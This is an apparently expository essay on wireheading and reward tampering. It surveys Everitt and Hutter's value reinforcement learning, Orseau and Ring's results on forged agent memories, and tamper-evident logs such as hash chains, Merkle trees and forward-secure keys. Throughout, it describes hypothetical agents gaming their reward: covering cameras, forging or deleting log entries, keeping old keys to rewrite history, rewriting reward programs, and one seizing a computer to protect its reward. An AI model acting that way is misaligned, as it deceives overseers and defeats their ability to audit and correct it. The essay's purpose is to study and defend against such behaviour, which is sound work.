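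V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

summed over states, rewards and utility functions. C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief in u after it has received r in state s.

This alone does not change what the agent chooses, because Everitt and Hutter prove that V(a) equals the ordinary expected reward. Their example is a chess agent that can either keep a game level or lose it. The agent considers two utility functions. Both give 0 to a level game, but the first gives −1 to a loss and the second gives +1. The first is correct, and the agent assigns it a probability of 2/3. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to read 1, it becomes certain that the second function is correct, because only that function gives a loss the value 1. It therefore prefers this plan, which it values at 1, to keeping the game level, which it values at 0. By setting the sensor, the agent manipulates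 the evidence to support a goal that is easier to achieve.

The remedy is to let the agent consider an action only if, in every state s it might lead to, B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r, where B is the probability that the agent receives r and C is the probability that an honest judge would give it. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C. An honest loss passes, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent keeps the game level.

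The general proof takes one line. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). The belief in u that the agent expects to have after the reward is therefore

Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

because B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The reward then disappears from the value of the action, which becomes Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s). The agent can still learn, since the reward that actually arrives will change its beliefs. It just can't expect any allowed action to move those beliefs in a direction of its choosing.

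Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could report rewards correctly, reverse their sign, always read −3 or always read 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could move directly to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor read 3. The value reinforcement learner worked out C with high precision, and under most settings the test allowed only states with an accurate sensor.

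The most demanding assumption is that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which the agent's designers have to ensure. In the experiment, it was enough to derive C from B using two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate. The number of such states must be at least the number of candidate utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. The experiment had ten candidates and seven possible rewards, so it needed only two states, but a million candidates with the same seven rewards would need more than 140,000. It is not known how well the method works when B and C agree only approximately.

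The proof also assumes that at least one action is allowed and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The second assumption is needed because the test doesn't catch every false sensor. If all the candidate functions give a situation the value 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes. The candidates can also cause trouble if they include the function "utility is whatever the sensor reads". It fits every reward the agent could receive, so no evidence can rule it out, and an agent that took it seriously could want to rig the sensor for its own sake.

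Finally, the proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, which leaves out most of what makes the cleaning robot's situation difficult, such as using three steps on a cover that benefits it later. Within those limits, value reinforcement learning removes the motive to falsify the reward on its way to the agent. It doesn't protect the agent's beliefs or code, which Everitt and Hutter leave to the work on self-modification. They call their results "a tentative starting point".

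### The history behind the beliefs

Dewey's agent applies its utility function directly to the interaction history, and Hibbard's infers its model of the world from that history. A value reinforcement learner that acted more than once would also need to learn from a stored record of past rewards. In the equations, the history is what actually happened, but in an embedded agent it is a file on a disk, which could be altered.

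Suppose that after the robot has covered its camera, something deletes the three steps in which it raised the cover. The remaining history shows a floor that was often dirty and then stayed spotless, perhaps because the family and the dog were away. The robot infers that the room is clean, and Hibbard's utility function assigns full utility even if the floor is covered in mud.

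## Altered memories and what a tamper-resistant log guarantees

If something erases the three steps in which the cleaning robot covered its camera, the robot may still be able to tell that its record is wrong. Orseau and Ring studied when an agent can do this in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). Earlier models gave the agent a perfect memory, but Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory, though not its code. They also gave the agent unlimited computing power, so if it can't detect a forgery, no real agent with the same evidence can.

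### True and counterfeit histories

In the usual model, each new observation joins the end of the history. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment gives the agent a complete memory at every step, and the agent acts on whatever that memory contains. Let mₜ be the memory at step t, a list of action–observation pairs. The history is true if it meets two conditions at every step:

1. mₜ contains exactly t − 1 pairs, one for each step so far.
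2. mₜ is the beginning of every later memory, so old pairs stay as they were and new ones join at the end.

A history is true if nobody has altered the stored record, and counterfeit otherwise. A true history can therefore still be wrong about the world. For example, if a covered camera shows a spotless floor and nobody alters the stored picture, the history is true even though the floor is filthy.

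Orseau and Ring first prove that an agent can recognise some forged histories. A deterministic agent always takes the same action after the same history, so it can run its policy on the recorded observations and compare the results with the recorded actions. If any action differs, someone has altered the record. Suppose the robot brushes the floor whenever the latest picture shows dirt, and otherwise moves on. If a forger replaces Tuesday's paw prints with a clean floor but leaves the brushing in the record, the robot can detect the change. To avoid detection, the forger must also change the action, and possibly every later action if the robot's policy takes the whole history into account.

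The check tests observations only through the actions they led to, so it cannot detect a forger who replaces one observation with another that would have led to the same actions.

Comparing recorded actions with the agent's policy can reveal altered memories only if the policy hasn't changed. Orseau and Ring point out that the agent could no longer make this comparison if the environment could also modify its code. Most trained systems have this problem even when nobody attacks them, because each round of training changes the policy. A robot whose network was retrained on Wednesday would need a copy of Tuesday's network to check Tuesday's record.

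Orseau and Ring's second theorem shows that a history can pass the check after any number of alterations. Suppose the memory holds 100 pairs. The environment behaves normally for ten steps, and the memory grows to 110. The environment then cuts it back to 105 and changes the last observation. The agent can't detect the change, because in the shortened record it has not yet acted on that observation. If the environment kept repeating this process on an agent that started with an empty memory, then after 1,000 steps the agent would remember about 500, and the environment would have altered its memory about 100 times. Every recorded action would still be the one its policy chooses.

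Orseau and Ring note that an environment can use this method to learn more from the agent than the agent can detect. For instance, a buyer who could truncate a sales agent's memory could make an offer, note the reply, erase the exchange and try a different offer. He could repeat this until he knew the lowest price the agent would accept, and the agent would remember only one short negotiation.

### A clock and an unpredictable agent

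A trustworthy clock would expose this trick. Orseau and Ring call a history watch-consistent if it contains as many pairs as there have been real interactions. An agent with a reliable count of 1,000 steps and a memory of only 500 can tell that some are missing. A robot that had lost the three steps in which it covered its camera would find its record three pairs short.

But a clock only counts entries, so a forger can still replace a memory with a false one of the same length. To avoid detection, the forger has to know which actions the agent would have taken in the false past. Orseau and Ring therefore ask which agents are predictable enough to deceive. They make three statements in response, supported by arguments rather than proofs.

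The first concerns the prediction-seeking agent, which gets credit for correct predictions. Suppose one world always shows it a 0 and another always shows it a 1. The agent soon learns to predict either world, after which its behaviour follows a computable rule. An environment can then switch the agent's memory at every step between a past full of 0s and a past full of 1s. Both memories have the right length and contain the right actions, so the environment can do this forever.

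Orseau and Ring argue that the same method works on a reward maximiser such as AIXI, which in some environments eventually stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Making it explore more may not protect it, because in some environments it must still follow a computable strategy most of the time to collect reward. A forger who can predict when it will do so can forge those parts of its past.

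They think the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, is much harder to deceive. According to their third statement, an environment can alter its memory only a finite number of times in ways that pass both checks. They argue by contradiction. If something could always predict the agent's next action, there could be two worlds that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to all others. The agent would never take an action that told these worlds apart, which contradicts an earlier result that such an agent eventually learns to separate them. So nothing can consistently predict its actions, which a forger would have to do to fill in a false past correctly.

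Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument. A forger might not need to predict anything if it could transform the real history into a different one that also passed the checks. Swapping every 0 with a 1 would fail because the agent's first action is always the same, but they have not ruled out subtler transformations. The guarantee of "a finite number" is also weak, since the number could be very large.

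The third statement is even less reassuring for agents that people could build. The ideal knowledge-seeker is unpredictable because no program can compute its behaviour. A deterministic agent on a real computer is a program, so a forger with a copy can run it on false observations and record what it does. The only protection left is the amount of computation needed to run the copy. An agent could become unpredictable by choosing some actions at random, but then it couldn't recompute those actions to check its own record. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its history.

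Orseau and Ring argue that encryption could, at best, protect an agent's memory only in environments that let the agent write to it. In their model, the environment writes the memory and the agent only chooses actions. In the worlds of constant 0s and 1s, for example, no action lets the agent put encrypted text into its record. A real robot can write to its disk, but if it also keeps the key there, anyone who can rewrite the disk can probably read or replace the key.

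### Agents that know their memory may be false

The agents described so far assume their memories are accurate. Orseau and Ring also consider agents that know the environment may have altered them, and prove that such an agent sometimes has to act at random. Suppose an environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every unrewarded step, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes a different action from the one it took at step 2. A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, would find the same memory each time, repeat its action and never get a reward. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability would get the reward about half the time.

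An agent that doubts its memory also needs some way to judge how that memory could have come about. It can't simply ask which environments would produce the memory at step t, because it doesn't know t. Orseau and Ring suggest giving a memory m the probability

P(m) = Σ w(q) × g(q, m) / Γ

where the sum is over every candidate environment q, and w(q) is the prior weight of q. The function g(q, m) adds up a weight γₜ for each step t at which q would produce the memory m, and Γ is the total of all these weights. An environment that always produces m therefore contributes its full weight. One that runs through every possible memory once contributes only w(q) × γₜ/Γ, where t is the step at which it reaches m. When the agent's actions also affect its memory, the formula averages over every sequence of actions that the agent could have taken.

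The agent's conclusions about its past depend heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose its memory is a string of a million ones. The environment may have added a 1 at every step for a million steps, or it may have shown the agent the same million ones at every step since the beginning. Orseau and Ring show that one natural choice of γₜ gives these explanations equal weight, so the agent has no basis for deciding whether it has a long past or only a memory of one. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign such probabilities.

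### Write-once storage and hash chains

Orseau and Ring's checks help an agent when something else has altered its memory. They don't prevent the agent from tampering with the record itself, because an agent that knows its own policy can forge a record that passes the checks. Its owner needs a record that she can check using something the agent cannot change.

The simplest such record is one that the hardware won't overwrite. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) mentions write-once disks and paper printouts. It is by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, who designed one of the early cryptographic logs. According to the paper, the computer administrator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An intruder who erased the files couldn't have erased the printout. An agent that can act physically could still destroy the paper, so write-once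 storage also has to be out of its reach.

Cryptographic logs use ordinary storage and make changes detectable instead of impossible. Most of them rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. In a hash chain, each value depends on the new entry and on the previous value, so the latest value depends on every entry so far. A toy version uses the rule

h(t) = 7 × h(t − 1) + x(t), modulo 101

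where x(t) is entry number t and "modulo 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Let h(0) be 1 and the entries be 5, 8 and 3. The first value is 7 × 1 + 5 = 12. The second is 7 × 12 + 8 = 92. The third is 7 × 92 + 3 = 647, which leaves a remainder of 41.

| What the forger does | Entries | Chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 8, 3 | 12, 92, 41 |
| Changes the 8 to 9 | 5, 9, 3 | 12, 93, 48 |
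| Swaps the first two entries | 8, 5, 3 | 15, 9, 66 |
| Deletes the second entry | 5, 3 | 12, 87 |
| Changes the 8 to 9 and the 3 to 97 | 5, 9, 97 | 12, 93, 41 |

Suppose the robot's owner has written 41 in a notebook. If she recomputes the chain from the entries on the disk, she will notice any of the first three edits because the last value will no longer be 41. She won't know from 41 alone which entry has changed or what it used to be. If she had also noted 12 and 92, the first value that failed to match would show her where the log was first altered.

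The notebook is essential. If the only copy of 41 is on the disk with the entries, the robot can change the 8 to 9, recalculate the chain and replace the 41 with 48. The chain is then valid for the entries 5, 9 and 3, and nothing on the disk shows that it was ever different. A chain ties the whole record to one number, so someone has to keep that number out of the agent's reach.

The last row of the table shows a forgery that would fool the owner even if she checked her notebook. Changing the 8 to a 9 brings the chain to 93, so the robot needs a last entry that returns it to 41. An entry of 97 works because 7 × 93 leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 101, and 45 + 97 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 41. A real hash function must make such an entry impractical to find.

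An agent that writes its own log could try an easier attack, because it can prepare two versions of an entry before the owner notes down anything. It could log the honest version and later replace it with the other. The two versions only need to give the same value, which cryptographers call a collision, and it doesn't have to be a particular value such as 41. With 101 possible values, about a dozen random candidates give an even chance of finding a collision. For a good hash function with 256-bit values, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ to match a value already written down. Both are far out of reach, but cryptographers sometimes find faster attacks on a hash function after it has been adopted. Schneier and Kelsey gave SHA-1 as an example of a suitable function, and cryptographers have since produced collisions for it. A log that has to last for decades therefore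 needs a way to protect old entries with a newer function before the old one fails.

Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) gives git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, as an example of a hash chain. Each saved version has an identifier that depends on the versions before it. Someone can still rewrite a project's history, but this changes every later identifier, so anyone who has kept one of the originals can tell.

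### Merkle trees

Confirming a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To show that Tuesday's picture belongs to a record whose latest value the owner noted on Sunday, someone has to recompute every step in between. A Merkle tree makes this faster. It hashes each entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains.

With eight entries, the first round of pairing gives four values, the next gives two and the last gives the root. To confirm that the third entry belongs to the tree, the owner needs the entry, the root and just three other values:

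1. the hash of entry 4, which she combines with the hash of entry 3
2. the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
3. the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

If her calculation produces the root she has on file, the entry is genuine. Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one value to the proof. A robot that logs a picture every second makes 86,400 entries a day, and the proof for any one of them needs 17 values.

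Decentralized Thoughts describes a large public example, Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Because the log is public, many people can hold copies of its root and compare them.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees to date many digital documents with each published value. A tree with ten rounds of pairing covers 1,024 documents, so publishing its root provides evidence for all of them. The paper also explains how to show that a document was created between two times. To show that it existed before a certain time, its owner causes an event that depends on it and that others can observe, such as publishing its hash. To show that it was created after a certain time, the owner needs it to include something nobody could have predicted earlier. The robot could put that morning's lottery numbers in its first entry and send a hash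 to its owner in the evening. She would then know that the robot had added everything in between on that day, but not whether it was accurate.

### Keys that change after every entry

The owner may not be able to collect a new value after every entry. Schneier and Kelsey designed their log for a machine that is often out of contact with any computer its owners trust, such as an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. They wanted entries made before an attacker took over the machine to stay protected until the next contact.

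Suppose the robot has a separate logging unit, which shares a secret starting key A₀ with the owner's phone. For entry number j, the unit does roughly the following:

1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, which gives the value Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry).
2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to calculate a tag for Yⱼ. Without the key, nobody can calculate the right tag.
3. It replaces the key with Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ) and permanently erases Aⱼ.

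The hash is easy to calculate forwards but impractical to reverse. If an attacker takes over after entry 500, the unit holds only A₅₀₁, and the attacker can't work back from it to A₃₀₀ to forge a tag for entry 300. The phone can check every tag because it has A₀ and can calculate all the later keys. The attacker can't read the old entries either, because the encryption keys come from the same sequence. Only an entry still in progress is exposed, because its key remains until step 3.

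The attacker can still delete entries. For example, the attacker could cut the log back to entry 299 but couldn't write a new entry 300 or a valid closing entry, so the owner would see that the log ended too early. The owner would also notice if the whole log were missing, because the phone received the starting key, which shows that a log should exist.

Cryptographers call this property forward security or forward integrity. A log has forward integrity if someone who learns the current key still can't insert, change, remove or reorder earlier entries without detection. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) covers the property more generally, with audit logs as one of its uses.

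Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine keeps erasing its keys until an attacker takes control. This is reasonable for an electronic wallet, but may be false for an AI agent that runs its own logging software. Such an agent could save every key from the first entry onwards and use them to forge any entry later. Even after a year of perfect behaviour, it could rewrite that year's entries if it had kept the keys, or if old keys had survived in a backup. So the log protects only entries made before the agent gained access to the logging unit, which could be long before it first tampered with anything. Designers would have to keep the logger and the erasing of its keys outside the agent's control from the start.

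### Outside witnesses

The most direct protection is to send every entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey say their more elaborate design is unnecessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine. If the connection is intermittent, the owner has to decide how often the logging machine should send its entries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest at least once or twice a minute for a machine that attackers are likely to take over once a minute.

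The same reasoning applies to an owner who collects only the latest chain value. If the owner collects it every hour, a robot with full control of its disk can rewrite up to an hour of its past, but changes to anything older would contradict a value it can't reach. OpenAI's copy of its agents' messages from July 2026 has the same weakness, because the agents could probably edit the messages for a day before OpenAI copied them.

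An outside witness would also have detected the environment's truncations in Orseau and Ring's second theorem, if the witness had received a chain value before each one. But in Orseau and Ring's model, the environment writes everything in the agent's memory, so it could also forge the witness's answer to the agent. A log therefore helps an agent trust its own past only if the agent has at least one channel that the forger doesn't control. The owner can check the agent's record more easily, because she can keep the witness's copy herself.

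Machines can also store evidence of one another's logs. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, machine 1 sends its latest chain value to machine 2, which adds the value to its own log and replies with its own latest value. Machine 1 then logs the reply. After many exchanges between many machines, if an attacker rewrites one log, it will conflict with the old values recorded in all the others. Several ordinary machines could also replace the trusted one if a logger kept parallel logs with different partners, or split its starting key into n pieces so that any m of them are enough to recover it.

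Witnesses can protect a log only if they don't help the forger. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service that would link each time-stamped document to others, and claimed that users didn't need to trust it. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* shows that the service and a single dishonest user could work together to back-date time stamps. If the witnesses for an AI agent's log are copies of that agent, they may share its motives, and adding more of them would provide little extra protection. A mixed group that includes people and simple machines seems safer.

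### What a sound log does and doesn't guarantee

Even when the hash function is sound and the witnesses are honest, the guarantees are narrower than the word "immutable" suggests.

| Claim about the log | Guaranteed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The entries are in the order in which the logger added them | Yes, up to the last value a witness holds | Reordering changes every later chain value |
| Nobody has secretly changed an old entry | Yes, if a witness had a chain value that covers it, or the logger had erased its key, before the attack | The forger can't reproduce the old value or tag |
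| The old entries still exist | No | The owner can detect a deletion but may have nothing to restore |
| Every event has an entry | No | A chain covers only what the logger adds to it |
| The entries are true | No | The logger hashes false data in exactly the same way as true data |
| Entries made after a takeover are honest | No | The attacker can now write whatever it likes with valid keys |

The last row is a more serious problem than it looks, because the log may not show when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey call this the main limitation of their work. An attacker can leave the old entries alone and keep writing normal-looking new ones. Schneier and Kelsey hope that a real system would log something like a break-in alarm before the attacker gained full control, and that the attacker would then want to remove that entry. But a careful attacker might avoid setting off the alarm,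 and could even log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that the owner would trust the entries the attacker wrote in between.

The order of entries can mislead in a similar way. If a logger waits an hour to add a picture, the chain is still valid, but the picture is in the wrong place. The chain shows the order in which entries were added, which matches the order of events only if the logger adds each entry promptly.

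For the cleaning robot, a well-protected log would let the owner detect any attempt to replace last Tuesday's images of paw prints. If the robot covered its camera on Wednesday, the log would faithfully preserve pictures that appear to show a clean floor. We can't tell from the log's cryptographic security whether the robot would have less reason to cover the camera in the first place.

### The Merkle Automaton

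Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, proposes building an AI agent's entire memory from tools of this kind. Wright calls the design the Merkle Automaton and specifies it formally as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules.

The design adds every change of state, piece of memory and step of reasoning to a Merkle tree and puts the tree's root on a blockchain, a public hash chain that many computers maintain together. New knowledge never overwrites the record, so an agent that revises a conclusion keeps both the old version and the new one. The blockchain's participants also agree on the time, which would give the agent something like the trustworthy clock in Orseau and Ring's model. The design also controls who can read the memory. Each reader's encryption keys depend on their level of access, and the agent can use a zero-knowledge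 proof to show that an entry is in the record without revealing its contents.

The agent is deterministic, and formal logic limits what it can conclude. An auditor could therefore rerun its reasoning and compare each step with the record, much as Orseau and Ring's agents check their own histories. The root on the blockchain would also expose a consistent false past that a forger had produced by running a copy of the agent. The combination is attractive in principle, but it's unclear how it could apply to systems such as language models, whose behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters rather than explicit logical rules.

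Any design of this kind also depends on who signs the roots that go onto the blockchain. If the agent signed them itself, it could record something false with a valid signature, and the blockchain would preserve it permanently. Replacing a signing key would be safer if both the old and new keys had to sign the announcement of the change. Anyone can generate a new key and sign with it, so the new key's signature alone wouldn't show that the old key's owner had agreed. Schneier and Kelsey's log avoids this problem because each key comes from the one before it, and the trusted machine can recalculate the whole sequence.

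The paper's listing names the author as Craig Wright PhD. A computer scientist named Dr Craig Wright has claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, but the High Court in London declared in 2024 that he was not. The judge found that he had committed forgery "on a grand scale" to support the claim, according to *COPA v Wright* (Wortley, 2024), an account from the opposing side's law firm. The Law Gazette also reported the judgment, in which the judge called the case a "most serious abuse" of the court's process. The shared name and interest in blockchains suggest that he may have written the paper, but they don't prove it.

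The 47-page paper describes no working implementation and reports no experiment, so the design can only be judged on its specification. It also does not discuss reward, so it offers no evidence about whether an agent with such a memory would wirehead.

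## Whether an unalterable record of the past removes the motive

A tamper-resistant log can help the cleaning robot's owner find out what happened. It would be worth much more if it also took away the robot's reason to wirehead. The argument that it would is short:

1. An agent wireheads by falsifying what it has experienced.
2. An agent with an unalterable log can't falsify what it has experienced.
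3. Such an agent therefore has to earn its reward by doing the task.

No published experiment appears to have tested this conclusion. People who design logs for AI agents usually have another purpose. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft circulated among internet engineers, describes append-only logs that outside witnesses countersign, so that anyone who hires an agent could check its claims about its own past without trusting the company that runs it. This would help the customer even if the agent's incentives stayed the same.

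The argument depends on an ambiguity in "experienced", which could mean only the record of earlier steps or also include the pictures now coming in. If it means only the record, premise 2 is true of a perfect log, but premise 1 is false of most wireheading. For example, a robot that covers its camera changes nothing on its disk. If it also includes incoming pictures, premise 1 is true of the covered camera, but premise 2 is false because the log can't stop the robot from covering the lens. A robot that rewrites its reward program doesn't falsify its experience in either sense.

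Theorists have in effect already studied agents with perfect logs. AIXI and the agents that Ring and Orseau offered a delusion box all act on a complete, unalterable history, yet the reward maximiser still uses the box. More generally, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal for an agent that maximises its reward signal, whatever corruption produced those rewards (Everitt and Hutter, 2018, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, superseded by their later work on reward tampering). This holds even if the history includes every action the agent took to tamper with its reward.

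### Past rewards drop out

Suppose the robot works for 100 steps and has 20 left. Let G be the sum of the rewards it has already received, and F(p) the reward it expects from following plan p for the remaining steps. The total for the whole period is G + F(p). To choose between plans p and q, the robot compares their totals:

[G + F(p)] − [G + F(q)] = F(p) − F(q)

G cancels because it adds the same amount to the total for either action. If the robot has earned 48 so far, cleaning brings its total to 48 + 12 = 60 and covering the camera brings it to 48 + 17 = 65. Covering is better by 5, and the difference would be the same if the robot had earned 0 or 80. Discounting doesn't change this, because the weights on past rewards are fixed too. Protecting G with a log therefore has no effect on the robot's choice.

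Past rewards cancel out because the robot's objective is a sum, but they may not cancel under other objectives. Suppose the robot's only objective is a total of at least 62, perhaps because its owner will replace it otherwise. With 48 so far, it needs 14 more, which it will get from cleaning only if it is lucky but will certainly get from the cover. With 55 so far, it needs only 7 and can almost always get them by cleaning. The past now affects the choice, and the robot can also cheat by changing the stored 48 to 62, which an unalterable log would prevent.

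Past rewards also matter as evidence. The robot uses past experience to predict what the cover will do, and an accurate record improves its predictions. If a cloth once fell over the lens and the rewards went up, a perfect log would prevent engineers from deleting that episode to make the robot forget it.

### Where a log does close a route

Some systems do base reward on stored records, and in those systems a tamper-resistant log can remove an opportunity to wirehead. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes an early example from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only found highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It got a very high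 rating because it seemed partly responsible for every good result.

If Eurisko had logged every proposal as it was made and calculated the ratings from that log, the parasitic rule could not have added itself to old proposals. It might still have gained high ratings by attaching itself to each new proposal before it was logged, since a log that prevents changes to old entries doesn't check whether new ones are accurate.

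A running total is the simplest stored score. If the robot's reward at the end of each day is the number in a file, the robot can write a larger number there. The owner can prevent this by discarding the file and adding up the logged rewards instead. To inflate its reward, the robot then has to get false rewards into the log when they are due, for example by covering its camera.

The log matters most when the whole reward comes at the end. Heinisch expects her agent that judges everything by its final utility function to wirehead whenever it can. Suppose the robot receives no reward until step 100, when a program counts the clean pictures on its disk and gives a reward of 1 for each. After 80 steps, 48 pictures look clean. The robot could use its last 3 steps to replace every dirty picture, or to rewrite the program so that it counts every picture as clean.

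| Plan for the last 20 steps | Payment with an ordinary disk | Payment with an unalterable log |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning | 60 | 60 |
| Cover the camera | 65 | 65 |
| Clean, then replace the dirty pictures | 100 | Not possible |
| Clean, then rewrite the counting program | 100 | 100 |

The log removes one of the two best plans. If the owner also puts the program out of reach, the robot's best remaining plan is to cover the camera. This is an improvement for her because the robot can no longer gain from steps it has already completed, so it can gain from false pictures for only 17 steps instead of a whole period. But the robot still faces the same choice between cleaning and covering the camera.

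Stored experience is also worth protecting when engineers use it for training. Suppose they use the policy-gradient formula with the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, and the robot earned 0 for standing idle on a dirty floor. Training on that entry discourages idleness with a strength of 0.6. If something changes the stored 0 to a 1, training encourages idleness with a strength of 0.4. An unalterable log prevents that change, so training on the entry still discourages idleness.

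An unalterable record also preserves misleading rewards. If a robot received a reward of 1 for standing idle while its camera was covered, the log entry is accurate, but training on it makes idleness more likely. Everitt and Hutter describe how this can become a loop. When an agent accidentally corrupts its reward signal upwards, a program that learns from the signal counts the accident as a success and makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

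They also consider a reward predictor, a program that learns a reward function from data a person provides, such as the owner's evening scores. Let D be the scores already given, and D′ the scores that would be given in a possible future. When planning, an agent with a dynamic reward function evaluates that future using the predictor as it would be after learning from both D and D′. An agent with a stationary reward function uses the predictor as learned from D alone.

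A log can protect D, but an agent with a dynamic reward function may still gain by influencing D′, perhaps by pestering the owner for higher scores. An agent with a stationary reward function gains nothing directly from false scores in D′, because it ignores them when it plans. It likewise has no motive to falsify D, since that would affect only later versions of the predictor. With a stationary reward function, then, the way the agent plans removes the motive, and the log mainly protects the scores from accidents and outsiders.

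Everitt and Hutter point out that judging by past scores alone has a drawback. Suppose the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but the predictor hasn't learned this yet. An agent with a stationary reward function is likely to steal until people correct the predictor, whereas one with a dynamic reward function may never start, because it foresees the correction.

### The program that reads the log

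A log contains no reward until a program reads it and produces a number, and an agent may be able to change that program. On some nights, Eurisko changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, which met the new standard. A complete and accurate record of its work would not have prevented this, because Eurisko changed the standard without altering the record. Lenat solved the problem by separating the reward function's source code from the code that Eurisko could modify.

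Everitt and Hutter imagine a more capable version, an automated system administrator that earns reward for keeping a computer fast and secure. While examining a suspicious process, it notices that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly, and that changing this variable raises its reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts encrypting the computer with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the number again, and all of this could happen with every log on the machine intact.

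The connection between the record and the reader is another weak point. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an agent is supposed to make paperclips, but its reward function gets the paperclip count from a sensor signal. The paper calls such an agent an "input register value optimizer". If the signal has no upper limit, the agent might try to set it to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even with a 1% chance of success, that plan has an expected value of 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, which no quantity of real paperclips could match, and a log of past production does not affect this comparison.

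The paper's safety interlock instead checks the agent's plans, and stops the agent if its expected utility rises above a set maximum. With 20 steps left, a limit of 14 would let the robot clean, which is worth 12, but would halt it if it planned to use the cover, which is worth 17. The limit has to be close to the utility of doing the task as intended, because a cover that took 7 steps to put up would be worth 13, which is more than cleaning but still under the limit.

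Designers could try to protect the program that reads the log as strongly as the log itself. Yampolskiy thinks a hidden, encrypted or hardwired reward function is likely to work for early systems and those less capable than people, but likely to backfire with a superintelligent one. Such a system might break the protection, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers once it realised they had restricted its access. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests making the reward function an agent that looks for situations in which the main system claims a high reward but a person would give a low one. This could make the reward function harder to fool, but it would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, at least in some respects, which is difficult to guarantee when that agent is very capable.

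A commenter on Heinisch's post argues that no redesign can prevent wireheading, because every agent has to calculate some measure of success, and an agent that can alter the calculation and learn that doing so raises the result will alter it. This is true of an agent that maximises whatever number the calculation will produce, but not of a current-RF agent, which gains nothing from the output of a rewritten program. The log doesn't explain this difference, since both agents could have the same log.

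### Rewards based on the whole history

An unalterable record becomes more useful if the reward depends on all of it. Everitt and colleagues call a reward function history-based if it takes every observation and action so far as its input:

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θₜ)

A reward function can't distinguish a clean floor from a good cover using only the latest picture. It might if it uses the whole history, which includes the motor commands that put the cover up. Suppose the robot's designers set the reward to 0 for every picture taken between the command that raises the cover and the command that removes it. With 20 steps left, covering the camera is now worth 0 and cleaning is still worth 12.

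The history-based rule gives the robot a reason to tamper with its record. On an ordinary disk, it could spend 3 steps raising the cover and 1 step deleting the commands. The remaining 16 pictures would each earn 1, for a total of 16, compared with 12 for cleaning. With an unalterable log, the robot can't delete the commands, so it does best to clean. This is the strongest case for using a log to prevent wireheading. Both the rule and the log are needed, because the rule removes the gain from covering the camera and the log stops the robot from recovering that gain by destroying the evidence.

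Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable history-based reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Such a policy allows only one action after each history, so a function that takes the whole history as input can give reward only as long as the agent has followed the policy. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, where an agent can stick fake diamonds on its lens, one such function rewards the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops.

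They describe this solution as "perhaps impractical", because anyone who could write down the right policy could simply install it. A useful reward function has to detect that the task is done and leave the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. For the robot, the function would also have to detect ways of faking the task. The rule about the cover doesn't apply to parking in front of a white wall or smearing the lens with cleaning fluid. If the designers miss one of these tricks, the log will accurately record the robot's commands, but the robot will still get its reward.

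History-based functions can express some tasks that Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation, cannot. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist even when the agent can see the state of the world. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that tasks that depend on the past may be the norm in practice, because people often think of a task as a sequence of milestones. For example, an owner might want the robot to sweep before it mops.

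There are too many histories for anyone to assign a reward to each one separately. If the robot has two kinds of picture and four possible actions, there are 8 combinations at each step and 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, histories of 20 steps. For this reason, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* doubts that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

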